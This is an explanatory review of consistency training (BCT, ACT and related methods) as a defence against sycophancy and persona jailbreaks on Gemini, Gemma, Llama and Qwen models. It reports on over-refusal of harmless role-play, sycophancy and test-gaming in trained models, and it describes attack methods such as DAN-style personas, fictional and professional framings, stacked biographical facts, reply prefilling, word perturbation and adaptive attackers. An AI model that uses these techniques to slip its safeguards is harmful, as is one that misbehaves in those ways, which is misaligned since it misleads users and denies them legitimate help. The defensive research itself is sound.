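# Whether consistency-trained language models resist new and adaptive persona attacks

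## What consistency training, persona attacks and adaptive attacks are

Consistency training fine-tunes a language model (trains a finished model a little further) to behave the same on two versions of a request. The clean prompt is the request by itself. The wrapped prompt is the same request surrounded by, or rewritten with, a wrapper, which is context meant to change the answer. Researchers first used the method against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and later against jailbreaks, prompts that lead a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

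A persona attack is context that leads a model to speak as a character and drop its usual refusals or values. Suppose a user asks a chat model who will win next year's cup final, and the model declines to name a team because it cannot know. The user then tells it to speak as an oracle who sees the future and never admits doubt, and asks again. This time it names a winner, although the character is the only new thing in the prompt. An invented football result is harmless, but the same method can work on a request for weapon instructions. Consistency training would teach the model to decline the question when told to speak as the oracle, as it did before. Training can include only a limited set of prompts like this, so it is an open question how well the model would resist characters and tricks that were not in the training set.

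### Kinds of persona attack

The best-known persona attacks tell the model which character to play. "Do Anything Now", or DAN, appeared on Reddit in January 2023. It told ChatGPT to play an AI without rules that could give the date and time, predict the future and make up whatever it did not know. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared over the preceding year, including DAN and its many variants, and compared their meaning with that of more than 13,000 ordinary prompts. Most of the jailbreaks were close in meaning to harmless prompts that ask the model to play a character in a game or story. A defence that rejects all role-play would therefore block many innocent users.

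Other attacks use a fictional or professional framing. In a fictional framing, the user asks for the forbidden material as part of a story. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that refuses to help build a bomb but complies when the user wants realistic fiction about building one. In a professional framing, the user claims a profession that would make the request seem legitimate. One training pair in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) matches a blunt harmful request with a rewrite in the voice of a chemistry professor preparing a safety lesson. Here the persona is the user's. The rewrite keeps no phrase from the original, so one cannot recover the clean prompt by cutting away a wrapper.

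The least obvious kind of persona attack contains no request for role-play, so a filter for such requests would not catch it. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) put 4, 16 or 32 biographical facts about a person before a question about the model's identity or beliefs. Each fact is harmless alone, but together they point to one person, and a model may begin to answer as that person and adopt their views. This is a problem when the person is someone like Hitler.

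### The training objective

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as an expected distance. In slightly adapted notation:

L(θ) = E[ d( f(x, τ₁; θ), f(x, τ₂; θ) ) ]

x is a request, θ is the model's weights, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting the request. The function f extracts the part of the model's behaviour that must match across the two presentations, d measures how much the two results differ, and E averages over the requests and presentations in the training set. Training adjusts θ to make L small.

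For a defence against jailbreaks, τ₁ leaves the request plain and τ₂ puts it in a jailbreak wrapper. The two best-studied versions differ in f and d. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) compares the model's responses, while activation consistency training (ACT) compares its activations, the internal values it computes while reading the prompt. Both take the response or activations for the plain request from the model as it was before this training and hold them fixed. Otherwise, training could also bring the distance to zero by making the model give in to both the plain request and the wrapped one.

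The model supplies its own targets, so nobody has to write a correct answer for every wrapped prompt. The developer still has to choose the set of wrappers, and Gautam and colleagues point out that changing τ changes the threat model.

### Two assumptions

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to wrapped prompts as it does to clean ones, so it relies on the clean behaviour being good. To test what happens when it is bad, Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned open-weight models until they tended to confirm a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, then applied consistency training. Sycophancy rose by an average of 18.8 percentage points after ACT and 10.0 after BCT. The ACT result was steady across runs, but BCT lowered sycophancy in 7 of 20 runs, so chance could explain why its average effect was an increase. Africa and Mani attribute the increases to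 the models already giving sycophantic answers to clean prompts, which training spread further.

The harm was specific to that flaw. In models trained to game tests instead of doing the task, the same two methods cut the gaming by about 50 points. Chat models also seem better protected than base models. Averaged over methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 and hardly moved in the versions tuned to follow instructions. However, the average score for compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose in 489 of 494 runs, though most of those runs used consistency methods other than BCT and ACT.

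Irpan and colleagues guarded against the problem by keeping only the training examples in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one. The assumption therefore holds for the requests in those examples, but it remains unverified for other requests.

The objective also makes sense only if the wrapper contains nothing that should change the answer. A user's wrong guess at a sum should not change it, but the text added in one of Africa and Mani's training pairs arguably should. In the clean prompt, the user asks what to do with a small emergency fund. In the wrapped prompt, the user adds that they will accept significant risk for higher returns. A good adviser might well answer the two differently, and a model trained to answer them alike has learned to overlook relevant information.

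Personas make this difficulty common, because people often ask for characters and have good reasons to. Someone who asks for a pirate wants the answer in a pirate's voice. Developers therefore want partial invariance, in which the model still refuses the same requests when it plays a character but can change its voice. The objective as written, however, penalises every difference that f records. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to ignore too much, and that their checks for this were not exhaustive.

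### Average and worst case

L is an average over a fixed list of wrappers, but an attacker needs only one wrapper that works. If a model refuses inside 999 of 1,000 wrappers and always complies inside the last, its average failure rate is 0.1%, but anyone who finds that last wrapper succeeds every time. With n equally weighted wrappers, the worst loss on the list can be up to n times the average loss, so the average doesn't usefully bound the worst loss when n is large.

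For wrappers outside the list there is no bound whatever. They carry no weight in the average, so the model could do anything on them and L would stay the same. What it actually does there depends on what it learned from the list. It may have learned to find the request underneath any framing, or it may have learned to recognise the particular framings it saw, and a low training loss is compatible with either. (Adversarial training, which grew up around image classifiers, replaces the average over attacks with a search for the worst one at each step.)

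A defence can work well against known jailbreak prompts but fail against slightly altered versions, as happened with early ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues ran 55 jailbreak prompts against the GPT-3.5 version and found an average success rate of 68.5%, with the best prompt reaching 99.8%. After an update in November 2023, the success rate of 39 of the 55 prompts fell below 10%. They then altered a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, and success rose from 47.7% back to 85.7%. Those models are long out of date and OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed, so the results are not evidence about consistency training in particular.

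### Four tests of a defended model

Every experiment tests on something held out of training. The meaning of the result depends on what that is, and "unseen attacks" can refer to any of the following.

- **New requests in known wrappers.** The model trained on a given role-play wrapper and now meets that wrapper around a different harmful request. Success shows that it did more than memorise the training requests. It shows nothing about other wrappers.
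- **New attack families.** A family is a group of attacks that share one method, such as instructed role-play or strings of characters added after the request. Here the whole family is missing from training. Published scores can blur this test with the easier one: Irpan and colleagues mixed seen and unseen jailbreaks in one test set, so their headline figures cover both. The biography experiment of Gautam and colleagues falls in between, since it trains on facts about one person and tests on 43 others, with new people but the same method.
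- **Multi-turn conversations.** The wrapper is now the whole history of the exchange, including the model's own earlier replies. Those replies do not exist until the conversation takes place, so no list of training pairs can contain them in advance. Gautam and colleagues run one such test, in which a user rejects every answer for up to 20 turns, although it measures displays of distress and not harmful compliance.
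- **Attacks optimized against the trained model.** A static attack is one that its maker fixed before the defence existed, or without reference to it. An adaptive attack is built against the particular defended model. Shah and colleagues trained a separate attacker model by reinforcement learning against each defended target and let it read the target's replies and revise its attempts.

The adaptive test comes closest to the worst case because its search adapts to the defended model's weaknesses, while in the other three tests the experimenter decides in advance what to try. It still gives only a lower bound on the danger, since a failed attack shows only that one search method failed on one budget. Shah and colleagues say that an attacker with direct access to the model's gradients, which show how each change to a prompt would shift its output, might get past their defences.

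### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which has two forms that newspapers and research papers do not always distinguish. The per-attempt rate is the share of attempts on which the model complies. The per-request rate is the share of harmful requests with which the model complies at least once in a given number of attempts. Shah and colleagues report the per-request rate for their jailbreak attacker, counting a request as broken if any of 40 attempts succeeds.

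If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 40, the chance is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. A model that looks nearly safe when each request is tried once can therefore fail on about a third of requests when an attacker tries each one 40 times.

The 33% figure assumes that every request has the same 1% chance of getting through on each try. If instead one request in a hundred always gets through and the rest never do, forty tries break no more requests than one. Attempts that build on earlier refusals are also not independent, and a good adaptive attacker can do better than 33%.

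Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the same formula and the same warning about adaptive attacks in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They also tested repeated sampling without a wrapper, using 50 harmful requests and Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. None of the requests succeeded on a single try. When they sampled 100 answers to each unchanged request at an ordinary randomness setting, an automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the figure near 42%. The test covered only one old model and a small set of requests, but it is relevant to the first assumption of consistency training because it suggests that a clean prompt that usually draws a refusal may not always draw one.

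Experiments produce thousands of responses, so researchers use automated judges to decide which ones count as compliance. The crudest judge searches for refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Other judges are language models that read and grade the response. Nguyen and colleagues applied both kinds to an attack that translates requests into less common languages. The phrase search gave the attack a success rate of 96.0%, while the language-model judge gave it 2.7%. Of the 50 final answers they examined from one of the three target models, 31 were just translations of the request back into English, which contain no refusal but don't help the attacker.

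Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) had already found, in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, that existing evaluation methods overstated jailbreak success compared with human judgment. They built a judge that scores how much useful harmful information a response contains. Shah and colleagues use that judge and count scores of at least one half as successes. Irpan and colleagues use a prompted Gemini model that records only whether the target refused. A 5% ASR therefore means different things in the two set-ups, so comparisons between methods are safest within a single experiment.

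A model can also get a low ASR by refusing harmless requests, since one that refuses everything scores zero. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Irpan and colleagues measured it with 191 harmless prompts that look dangerous, so few that their estimate for a single model can be off by about nine points in either direction. For persona attacks, the matching harmless case is a request to play a pirate. A defence that refused every request to play a character would score very well on ASR but would take away something many people use chat models for.

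## Training against one bias and testing on eight others (2024)

The first evidence on whether resistance to one wrapper spreads to others comes from work on misleading hints. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced BCT and used it to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, to ignore one kind of hint. They then tested the model on that hint and on eight biases it had not been trained on.

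Chua and colleagues were concerned that a model which explains its reasoning step by step can be swayed by something it never mentions. When asked how an oil spill affects the nutrients available to plants, GPT-3.5 reasoned that spills usually reduce them and chose option A. When the prompt favoured option B, it argued that oil breaks down and adds nutrients on balance. Someone who read only the second answer could not tell that a hint had produced it. They checked 1,040 answers that followed a bias, and for seven of the nine biases the reasoning never mentioned the bias.

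### How BCT works

1. Give the original model the clean question, ask it to think step by step, and record its answer.
2. Add a hint towards a randomly chosen option, and pair this wrapped question with the recorded answer.
3. Fine-tune the model to write the recorded answer when it reads the wrapped question.

The hint points to a random option, so it is sometimes right. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, and its answer would still depend on the hint.

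Irpan and colleagues describe the last step as minimising the standard cross-entropy loss. Written out, it is:

L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ], with y sampled from p_θ₀(· | clean prompt)

θ₀ stands for the model's weights before training, and yₜ is the t-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the recorded answer. The loss is high when the wrapped prompt makes the model's own clean answer seem unlikely to it. (The 2024 runs also trained the model to predict the prompt itself, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service had no setting to prevent this.)

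Suppose the original model answers the clean oil question with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and a hint towards B changes this to 40% and 60%. Before training, the average loss on the final letter is −(0.8 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.6), or about 0.84. If training brings the model back to 80% and 20% despite the hint, the loss falls to its minimum of 0.50. A model that chose A 95% of the time would have a higher loss, 0.64, even if A were correct, because BCT trains the model to match its original behaviour on the clean question, including its mistakes.

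The training set had 10,000 such pairs, half with written reasoning and half with bare answers. In every pair, the hint was a user's suggestion about the answer, which Chua and colleagues call Suggested Answer. GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of the hint, and its position in the prompt varied. Another 10,000 examples of ordinary instructions, with GPT-3.5's own responses, helped the model keep following instructions.

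Any further training might change how a model reacts to hints, so Chua and colleagues also trained a control on clean questions paired with the model's own clean answers. They averaged each version's results over eight training runs.

### Results on the nine biases

The main measure is the biased reasoning rate (BRR):

BRR = P(model picks wrong answer X | prompt biased towards X) − P(model picks X | clean prompt)

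GPT-3.5 picked the wrong answer that the user suggested 35.5% of the time, and picked the same answer 12.5% of the time with no suggestion, so its BRR was 23 percentage points. BCT reduced this to 3 points, a drop of 86%. Two of the biases, Are You Sure? and Positional Bias, favour no particular answer, so for those two, the BRR is how often the model changes its answer.

The test questions came from datasets not used in training, so for the eight held-out biases both the wrapper and the question were new. The table gives the BRR in points, and its last column shows the rate after BCT divided by the original rate.

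| Bias | What sways the model | Original | Control | BCT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested Answer (trained) | The user suggests an answer | 23 | 16 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Wrong Few-Shot | The same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Are You Sure? | The user questions a correct answer | 50 | 39 | 17 | 0.34 |
| Squares | A black square marks the right answer in the examples and a wrong one in the question | 52 | 34 | 21 | 0.41 |
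| Distractor Fact | An irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Hindsight | Examples in which good bets always won, then a bet whose outcome misleads | 34 | 33 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Post Hoc | A wrong answer placed in the model's own earlier turn | 33 | 32 | 25 | 0.74 |
| Argument | An argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 | 0.89 |
| Positional Bias | The order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 | 0.95 |
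| Held-out average | | 43 | 38 | 27 | 0.63 |

The held-out average fell by 37%, so training on one kind of hint helped with others. But the control's average also fell, from 43 to 38 points, so nearly a third of the reduction came from further training alone. BCT beat the control on every held-out bias except Positional Bias.

Similarity to the training hint did not predict how well the resistance would transfer. Chua and colleagues consider Post Hoc and Wrong Few-Shot perhaps the most similar to it, since both state that a particular answer is correct. Of the eight biases, training reduced Wrong Few-Shot the most, but it helped less against Post Hoc than against the black squares, which make no claim about the answer in words.

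Positional Bias and Argument changed least. Chua and colleagues suggest that Positional Bias is hard to train away because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to ignore. There is also no clean version of the prompt, since the options must appear in some order. They suggest that Argument gives the model flawed reasoning to copy, whereas the other biases probably work by fixing its attention on one answer. They did not test either explanation.

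The variety of the training hints mattered a great deal, and more than the number of examples. Training on one wording of the hint instead of many gave a held-out ratio of 0.80, not far below the control's 0.88. A run with only 2,000 BCT examples among 100,000 still lowered the ratio to 0.66. If persona attacks behave similarly, many versions of one attack would be a better use of training data than many requests inside the same version.

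BCT reduced the influence of hints, but it did not teach the model to ignore irrelevant changes in general, such as different wording. Chua and colleagues reworded each of 600 questions in ten ways and measured how much the model's answers varied using entropy, which is zero when all ten answers agree. The original model scored 1.01 bits, and the BCT and control models both scored 1.10.

After training, accuracy also fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require a model to follow unusual instructions, such as copying a text with its errors intact. The control scored 49.5%. Accuracy on ordinary clean questions hardly changed. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to ignore instructions that merely look misleading. The same side effect could impair harmless role-play.

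### The 2026 results and the test that resisted

The 2024 experiment used one model, now long out of date, and one consistency training method. Gautam and colleagues repeated the sycophancy test on five open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. They tried BCT, ACT and two new methods that, like ACT, match internal states rather than responses. Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) matches values inside the MLP blocks, which process each token after attention has gathered information from the others.

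The first two columns of results below are BRR ratios, where 1.00 means no improvement. The last column is the share of answers that agree with the user on a sycophancy test from Anthropic, where 50% means no sycophancy.

| Method | Held-out biases | Hints on exam questions | Anthropic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
| BCT | 0.78 | 0.95 | 78% |
| ACT | 0.04 | 0.03 | 80% |
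| MLPCT | 0.19 | 0.10 | 84% |
| AttCT | 0.02 | 0.09 | 84% |

AttCT and ACT almost eliminated the held-out biases, and MLPCT removed about four fifths of the effect. BCT did much worse and hardly helped even against hints on exam questions. That conflicts with the 86% reduction reported in 2024 and with Irpan and colleagues, who found BCT and ACT about equally good against sycophancy. This may be because Gautam and colleagues trained on only 4,000 prompts and adjusted a small set of added weights, not the whole model. They acknowledge that full fine-tuning might behave differently, so BCT's ranking against the other methods remains uncertain.

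On the Anthropic test, every method left most of the sycophancy in place, removing between 15% and 30% of the original agreement above 50%. BCT's average depends heavily on one model, Gemma 3 27B, where agreement fell from 92% to 46%. Across the other four models, it fell only from about 90% to 87.5%. Gautam and colleagues list the test among those that resist all current consistency methods, and the Gemma result would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

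Both test sets measure sycophancy, but the questions with hints have a correct answer that doesn't depend on who is asking. Many of the Anthropic questions, which come from a political quiz and from surveys of philosophers and language-technology researchers, have no agreed answer. In an example that Chua and colleagues print, a user says that governments should regulate language technology, then asks whether to agree or disagree with that claim. GPT-3.5 took this as a question about the user's opinion and reasoned that, because the user agrees, the answer must be "agree". Chua and colleagues left this test out of their suite because the model stated openly that it was answering from the user's point of view.

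The difference affects what consistency training can achieve. In a factual question, the hint can be removed, and the model's answer without it is a sensible target. In a LessWrong post summarizing their work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues recommend matching internal states for failures of this kind, where each position in the wrapped prompt has a clean counterpart. When an Anthropic question omits the user's opinion, the model must either give its own view or decline, and it is less obvious that its answer should stay the same when the opinion is included.

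These results cannot show which difference matters most, because the test sets differ in subject, format and scoring all at once. A useful experiment would add the same removable hint to factual questions and opinion questions, but train on only one kind. The Anthropic test is arguably closer to a persona attack, because in both, information about a person changes whose views the model expresses. A model can become nearly immune to hints on factual questions and still change its expressed views in this way.

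### Why a hint is not an attack

All eight biases are static in the previous section's terms, because nobody wrote them to defeat the trained model. Chua and colleagues took most of them from earlier research and dropped a few others that did not affect GPT-3.5 enough to measure. They therefore selected for strength against the original model, and they did not search for new hints after training.

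Even without a search, an attacker could pick Argument, the strongest of the eight held-out biases in the table both before and after training. Its rate fell from 67 points to 59, or about 12%, while the average fell by 37%. An attacker who could also rewrite the argument after each failure would probably raise the rate above 59 points.

Several of the test prompts help the model resist the bias. The Argument prompts say that the user does not know whether the argument is correct, and the Wrong Few-Shot prompts tell the model to ignore any wrong labels. This wording makes it fair to count a biased answer as a mistake, but someone writing a jailbreak would leave it out and insist that the model stay in character.

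## The jailbreak tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025)

In October 2025, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied consistency training, earlier used against misleading hints, to jailbreaks. They compared BCT with ACT, a method they introduced, on the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open-weight Gemma models. BCT cut Gemini's ASR on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. That test set mixed jailbreaks from the training set with new ones, so it is hard to say how much of the resistance would carry over to an unfamiliar attack.

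### The training pairs

The clean prompts were harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection. Irpan and colleagues wrapped each one in several ways. They asked the model to play a role, added text before or after the request, or hid it in a long list of harmless ones. They then ran the original model on both versions and kept a pair only if the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 pairs, depending on how readily the original model refused.

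Because of this filter, every BCT target in the jailbreak experiment is a refusal. The filter excludes any pair that matches a harmless request in a role-play wrapper with the helpful answer the model gives without the wrapper, although such pairs would fit the idea of consistency just as well. Developers usually add examples of harmless requests that look dangerous, to stop a model from refusing too much. Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the training methods in isolation.

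### How ACT works

Irpan and colleagues first checked whether matching activations would help. They tested Gemma 2 2B on questions that included a hint towards a wrong answer. While the model read each question, they overwrote its activations with those it had computed for the same question without the hint, a technique called activation patching. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

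Patching is not a practical defence, because it requires the clean prompt and nobody can reliably extract that from an arbitrary jailbreak. ACT instead trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself. Its loss is:

L(θ) = E_{t,l} [ ‖ h_{θ,t,l}(wrapped prompt) − h_{θ₀,t,l}(clean prompt) ‖² ]

Here h_{θ,t,l} is the residual stream at token t after layer l. The residual stream is the list of numbers the model keeps for each token, and each layer adds to it. θ₀ is again the original model, whose activations are the fixed target. E averages over all layers and over the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

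Suppose the clean prompt is "What is 2 + 2?" and the wrapped prompt adds a sentence before it claiming that a maths expert would answer 5. The shared ending is the whole question. A language model reads from left to right, so the sentence about the expert can affect its activations for the question, and ACT trains the model to remove that influence. The added sentence is not in the clean prompt, so it has no sensible target activations. When Irpan and colleagues tried training on every position, the model's behaviour became unstable.

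This restriction matters for persona attacks because they can add text after the harmful request. In one role-play prompt that Irpan and colleagues print, a reminder to stay in character follows the request. The ending this prompt shares with the clean one would be little more than the marker that closes the prompt, so the loss would ignore the model's activations on the request itself. The model can still learn from the marker, since the activations there draw on everything before it. Irpan and colleagues report that ACT reduced the success of jailbreaks that add text at the end, but they give no separate figures for these jailbreaks.

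ACT gets no training signal from attacks in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. Gautam and colleagues explain that those words come after the whole prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical with and without them.

### Results on five models

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT with two other training methods. The first, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same wrapped prompt. It makes the model more likely to give the refusal it gave to the clean prompt and less likely to give the harmful answer that the wrapper drew out. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on refusals from an older model (Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemma 2 for Gemma 3).

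The tests measured attack success rate (ASR) on 1,068 prompts built from ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, and 2,040 from WildguardTest, a set of human-labelled jailbreak attempts. They also measured over-refusal on harmless requests from XSTest and WildJailbreak. In each cell below, the first number is the average ASR over the two harmful sets, and the second is the average share of harmless requests that the model answered. Both are percentages, rounded to whole numbers.

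| Model | No training | BCT | ACT | DPO | Older model's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 47 / 83 | 9 / 80 | 19 / 82 | 12 / 76 | not run |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58 / 84 | 10 / 81 | 19 / 85 | 8 / 81 | not run |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 / 94 | 27 / 89 | 58 / 95 | 22 / 89 | 11 / 83 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66 / 95 | 15 / 91 | 48 / 97 | 10 / 81 | 12 / 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 / 94 | 6 / 76 | 38 / 88 | 6 / 74 | 13 / 85 |

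BCT reduced jailbreaks on Gemini far more than ACT did, with an average attack success rate of 5.7% against 38.1%. But it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Gemini answered 93.8% of them before training, 88.3% after ACT and 75.5% after BCT. Irpan and colleagues conclude that ACT had almost no effect on harmless requests. This is true of the Gemma models, but Gemini's score fell by more than five points, though the harmless test sets are too small to measure such a drop precisely.

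ACT was much more effective on the two Gemma 2 models than on the newer ones, and the paper does not explain why. Its ranking below BCT is also unsettled. Gautam and colleagues left ACT out of their jailbreak tests, and Shah and colleagues found that ACT outperformed BCT on two Qwen3 reasoning models under adaptive attack.

Gemini trained with both losses at once had an ASR of 6.6% and answered 75.7% of harmless requests, about the same as with BCT alone. Irpan and colleagues suspect that the BCT loss dominated, because ACT works best with a very small weight. The two methods change a model differently. In a sycophancy run on Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the clean and wrapped activations further apart, while ACT hardly lowered the BCT loss.

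### How much of the gain is due to consistency

DPO matched BCT on Gemini and had a lower ASR on three of the four Gemma models. DPO used the same clean-prompt refusals as BCT, and Irpan and colleagues call it a variant of BCT, so this result is not evidence against consistency. Unlike BCT, DPO also pushes the model away from its harmful answers, which may have made it too cautious. On Gemma 3 27B, the DPO model answered 81% of harmless requests and the BCT model answered 91%.

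Training on the older models' refusals is a better comparison, since it uses the same wrapped prompts as BCT but not self-generated targets. It cut Gemini's average ASR from 57.5% to about 12.6%, most of the reduction BCT achieved. On both Gemma 3 models, it lowered ASR more than BCT did. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from training on refusals to wrapped requests, regardless of which model wrote them.

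The methods are harder to rank, because in all three comparisons the one with the lower ASR also refused more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues selected one run per method using a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and they note that some other BCT settings on Gemini produced a smaller drop in ASR and a smaller rise in refusals of harmless requests. A fairer test would tune the methods until they answer the same share of harmless requests, then compare their ASRs. On these results, an engineer who wanted Gemini to stay helpful could reasonably prefer training on the older refusals to BCT.

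Unlike Chua and colleagues, Irpan and colleagues did not train a control model on clean prompts alone. They compared their trained models only with the untrained model and with models trained on wrapped prompts in other ways. A clean-prompt control would have been useful because training on refusals to plain harmful requests might by itself have made the models more cautious.

The stronger argument for training a model on its own current answers is that old answers can go out of date. If a developer changes its rules on what to refuse, a fixed set of refusals will still train the model to follow the old rules, whereas consistency training takes its targets from the model's current behaviour. Training on old answers can also pass on the weaknesses of the model that wrote them. In the sycophancy experiments, fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo cut Gemini's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice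 exam, from 90.3% to 66.4%.

Training on refusals by Gemini 2.0 Flash did much less damage. After jailbreak training, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84.9% on MMLU with these older refusals and 85.4% with BCT, both about five points below the untrained model's 90.3%. If Irpan and colleagues ran MMLU the same way in both experiments, jailbreak training lowered the score, and they do not discuss the drop.

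### Known and new jailbreaks

The harmful test requests came from different collections than the training requests, so the experiment does test new requests. The appendix describes the test wrappers only as "a mix of seen and unseen jailbreaks" used to evaluate generalization. It does not list them, give the proportion of each kind, or report separate success rates. It also does not specify whether an unseen jailbreak was a new attack family or a new version of a familiar one.

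The ASR on unseen jailbreaks can be at most the overall ASR divided by the share of test prompts that used them. For Gemini on ClearHarm after BCT, that limit would be 5.8% if half the prompts used unseen jailbreaks, but 29% if only a tenth did. For Gemma 3 4B, which had an overall ASR of 33.7%, the limit would be 67% even if half did.

BCT also removed a larger share of successful attacks on ClearHarm than on WildguardTest for all five models. The shares were 96% and 82% for Gemini and 95% and 61% for Gemma 2 27B, but the gap for Gemma 3 4B was less than two points. One possible reason is that WildguardTest prompts come with jailbreaks that other people wrote, which may resemble the training wrappers less. The requests also differ between the sets, so the gap is only weak evidence that the defence transfers imperfectly.

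Gemini answered fewer harmless requests after BCT. The WildJailbreak prompts in this test are harmless but written to look like jailbreaks, and Gemini answered 98.1% of them before BCT and 73.1% afterwards. A model that had learned to find the request underneath the framing would have kept answering them, so Gemini had apparently learned, at least in part, to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks. It also became more cautious in general, since its score on XSTest fell from 89.5% to 77.9%. The Gemma models lost at most eight points on WildJailbreak.

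A defence of that kind could still block many new attacks that resemble the old ones. It would protect less against a persona attack in an unfamiliar style, and it could make a model worse at innocent role-play. Training on harmless requests inside the same wrappers might prevent the role-play problem. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding suitable data would fix the over-refusal, but they did not try it.

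All the test prompts were static, and the 2.9% is a per-attempt rate, so a persistent attacker could do better. Irpan and colleagues also turned off Gemini's thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, so these results don't show whether reasoning would help the model notice an attack or make it more vulnerable.

### Refusing outright and dodging in character

When the trained Gemini models responded safely to a role-play jailbreak, they either dropped the character and refused directly or kept the character's voice but withheld the content the user wanted. Irpan and colleagues call the second kind of response dodging.

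In one example, the prompt tells the model to play a boastful genius who never turns down a question, then asks how to extract an ingredient for an illegal drug. The BCT model dropped the character and refused. The ACT model stayed in character, boasting as it warned that the process was dangerous and illegal, and gave no instructions. In another example, where the character was an amoral chatbot, both models refused directly, and the ACT model gave a longer explanation.

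Both models gave both kinds of response, but Irpan and colleagues found that the ACT model dodged more often. They give no counts. They suggest that BCT makes responses more uniform because it trains the model to reproduce particular words. This seems plausible, since the BCT targets are refusals to clean prompts, which contain no character to play. Each training example therefore teaches the model to drop the character as well as withhold the information.

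For an ordinary user, dodging is arguably the better behaviour, because it keeps the role-play going and changes only the part that would cause harm. But it may also be riskier, because the user has an obvious follow-up if the model is still speaking as a character who never refuses. A test with one message per conversation cannot show how the model would respond to that follow-up.

The automated judge checks whether a response fulfils the harmful request, so it should count both kinds as safe. Dodges are presumably harder to classify. Irpan and colleagues checked 80 of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with 91%, but they agreed with only 79% of 104 decisions about whether a model had refused a harmless request. They deliberately picked difficult cases, so the judge was probably more accurate over the whole test.

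### When the clean behaviour is bad

BCT moves a model's rate of misbehavior on wrapped prompts towards its rate on clean prompts, so it helps when the clean rate is lower and does harm when the clean rate is higher. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that without the filter on the training pairs, a developer could train a model to be consistently unsafe.

Africa and Mani examined what consistency training does to models that already misbehave. They built 108 models with deliberate flaws: sycophancy, gaming tests, reliance on a misleading shortcut in restaurant reviews, and emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. They then applied seven methods, including BCT, ACT, and training a model on its most confident answers, on its own revised drafts, or on answers that stayed the same across formats.

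Despite the increases in sycophancy described earlier, BCT and ACT each cut emergent misalignment by about 17 percentage points. On the restaurant reviews, BCT reduced reliance on the shortcut by 13.2 points, while ACT increased it by 9.5.

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens a flaw that is stable across prompts and weakens one that is erratic. Sycophantic answers tended to follow one pattern of agreement and praise, while attempts to game a test varied widely. Model size may also matter. The five methods other than BCT and ACT usually reduced test-gaming in models of up to 20 billion parameters, but increased it in all ten runs on 70-billion-parameter models, by an average of 23 points.

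The paper's explanation for the rise in sycophancy, that the clean answers were often sycophantic already, is hard to reconcile with its example training pair. The clean prompt asks only for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the user's wrong answer appears only in the wrapped prompt. The model has nothing to agree with in the clean prompt, so c should be close to zero and BCT should have reduced sycophancy.

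Another possible cause is that the training damaged the models' general abilities. The BCT and ACT models averaged 25.7% and 28.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while models trained with the other five methods scored about 52%. The paper's capability tables do not all agree, so the exact loss is uncertain. A badly damaged model might confirm a wrong sum because it can no longer do the arithmetic, and it might game tests less because it can no longer work out how.

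Africa and Mani also used a different version of BCT. According to their appendix, they matched the model's word-by-word predictions over the shared ending of each pair, whereas Irpan and colleagues trained the model to write out a complete recorded response. The sycophancy result is therefore a good reason to retest a model after consistency training, but it is weak evidence that Irpan and colleagues' version of BCT would spread a flaw.

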